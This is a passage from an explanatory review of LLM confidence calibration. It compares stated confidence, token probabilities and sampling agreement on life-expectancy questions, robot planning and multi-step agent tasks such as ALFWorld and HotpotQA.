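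To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues also asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die. The models then stated how likely their guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers checked these estimates against official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

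Michael and colleagues were able to compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar expected calibration errors, but stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated because token probabilities tended to be even higher.

This result is compatible with the poor performance of stated confidence in the tests by Müller and colleagues. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with letter probabilities that the models' reasoning had already distorted, while Müller and colleagues compared it with agreement between samples. The two groups also measured different properties, and stated confidence can have a lower ECE than the token probabilities but still barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

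The way the researchers asked for confidence may also matter. Michael and colleagues had the models divide 100% among all the options, so each alternative got a number, whereas Müller and colleagues asked afterwards how likely a finished answer was to be right. In Yuan and colleagues' robot tests, the written scores that worked better than token probabilities also had to sum to 1 across the options. No experiment covered here isolates this difference, but it would be easy to test in a planner.

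Stated confidence is coarse, however a developer asks for it. On the life expectancy questions, 91.4% of the confidence values stated by chat-tuned models and 61.1% of those stated by reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities. If a planner states 0.95 for half of its choices, no threshold can separate those choices, so a small change in the threshold can switch the robot between asking about half of its decisions and asking about none.

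### Confidence over a sequence of actions

In a household task, a planner may be right about the next step and still fail at the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* includes experiments in which software agents stated, at every step, the probability that the current action was right and the probability that the whole task would succeed.

One test was HotpotQA, where an agent had at most six steps to search for articles and answer questions that need several facts. The other was ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task. ALFWorld has a built-in expert planner that can count the steps left to the goal, so the researchers could tell exactly which actions had moved the agent further from it.

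They compared the agents' forecasts of success with the product of the step confidences up to that point, and with a baseline that used only the current step number. The table gives the AUROC first and then the ECE, both computed from the forecasts at every step and the final outcome.

| Test and model | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 / 0.125 | 0.630 / 0.084 | 0.562 / 0.046 |
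| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.533 / 0.209 | 0.732 / 0.193 | 0.755 / 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 / 0.650 | 0.662 / 0.093 | 0.768 / 0.009 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted success better than the agent's own forecasts did. Llama's forecasts of success were usually higher in the episodes that failed. The step count is predictive because successful episodes end early, while failing ones run to the step limit. The easiest type of task took 16.3 steps on average and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the hardest took 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The product of step confidences falls with every step, so its high AUROC may also come partly from the step count.

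The comparison of ECEs favours the baseline because the researchers fitted it to outcomes from the same test but did not adjust the agents' forecasts in this way. In the HotpotQA test with Qwen, the stated forecast's advantage in AUROC was also too small to be reliable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen on the same questions (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but its forecasts were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248. They still ranked successes above failures better than the step number did, which was no better than guessing because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short.

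The forecasts shifted toward overconfidence as the tasks went on. In ALFWorld, Qwen's forecast was 12 percentage points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Llama's went from 30 points too high to 83. An ECE calculated over all the steps can hide this shift, and a correction fitted to all the steps can lower the ECE without removing the shift. In the HotpotQA test, isotonic regression lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

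Confidence in single actions was no better for detecting the first mistake. When Llama first took an action that moved it further from the goal, its stated confidence averaged 0.844. About 96% of its actions did not move it further from the goal, and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below that rate at the start and end of the episodes. Its usual confidence was therefore roughly 0.83 to 0.85, about the same as for its first mistake. Both models later made up the lost ground in about 60% of the episodes with a mistake, but they completed the task in only 10% or fewer, often having used too many steps to finish.

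ALFWorld also tests a common shortcut for estimating success on long missions, multiplying the success rates of the steps as if mistakes were independent. For Qwen, this predicts that 49.0% of 20-step sequences contain no mistake, but 62.2% contained none. For 50-step sequences, the prediction was 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%. The predictions were too low because mistakes tend to cluster in the same episodes, which leaves more episodes without any. A calculation that assumes independent misses, like the one for teams of robots, may therefore demand more certainty per decision than a mission needs.

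If each stated confidence is too high, multiplying them causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the chance that the whole chain is correct. In a separate experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. KnowNo avoids this problem by using the lowest probability in a task instead of the product, and calibrating it against labelled tasks.

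The agent experiments didn't measure option probabilities or agreement between samples, so they can't show whether these measures rank the same way for actions as for exam questions. Stated confidence was unreliable in both settings. Agreement is still promising for planning because a program can sample ten possible next actions before the robot carries out any of them. However, its advantage on exam questions is not yet evidence that it would detect a robot's first wrong step in a kitchen.

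### Models that don't return token probabilities

The choice of measure sometimes depends on what the model's provider returns. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 returned no token probabilities, DeepSeek's service returned none that the researchers could use, and GPT-4o returned only the five most probable tokens at each position. The researchers ran the two Llama models themselves and could record the token distributions, but doing so slowed the models considerably. Providers can change what they return, so a developer should check what is available for the exact model before building a planner around option probabilities.

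Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's text, so they work with any model. The original form of P(True) also needs token probabilities, but a program can approximate it by sampling the model's verdict several times.

A limit of five tokens can be almost as bad for a planner as having no probabilities. If a space or the word "The" is one of the five tokens, at least one letter from a list of five options is missing. Michael and colleagues gave missing letters a probability of 0, which makes little difference to the ECE because these are the least likely options. It can matter a great deal in conformal prediction, where a right option with a probability of 0 gets the worst possible score of 1. With 400 calibration examples and a target of 85%, the ordinary rule takes the 341st smallest score, so 60 such cases are enough to make that score 1 and lower the probability threshold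 to 0. Every option then passes, and the robot asks about every decision.
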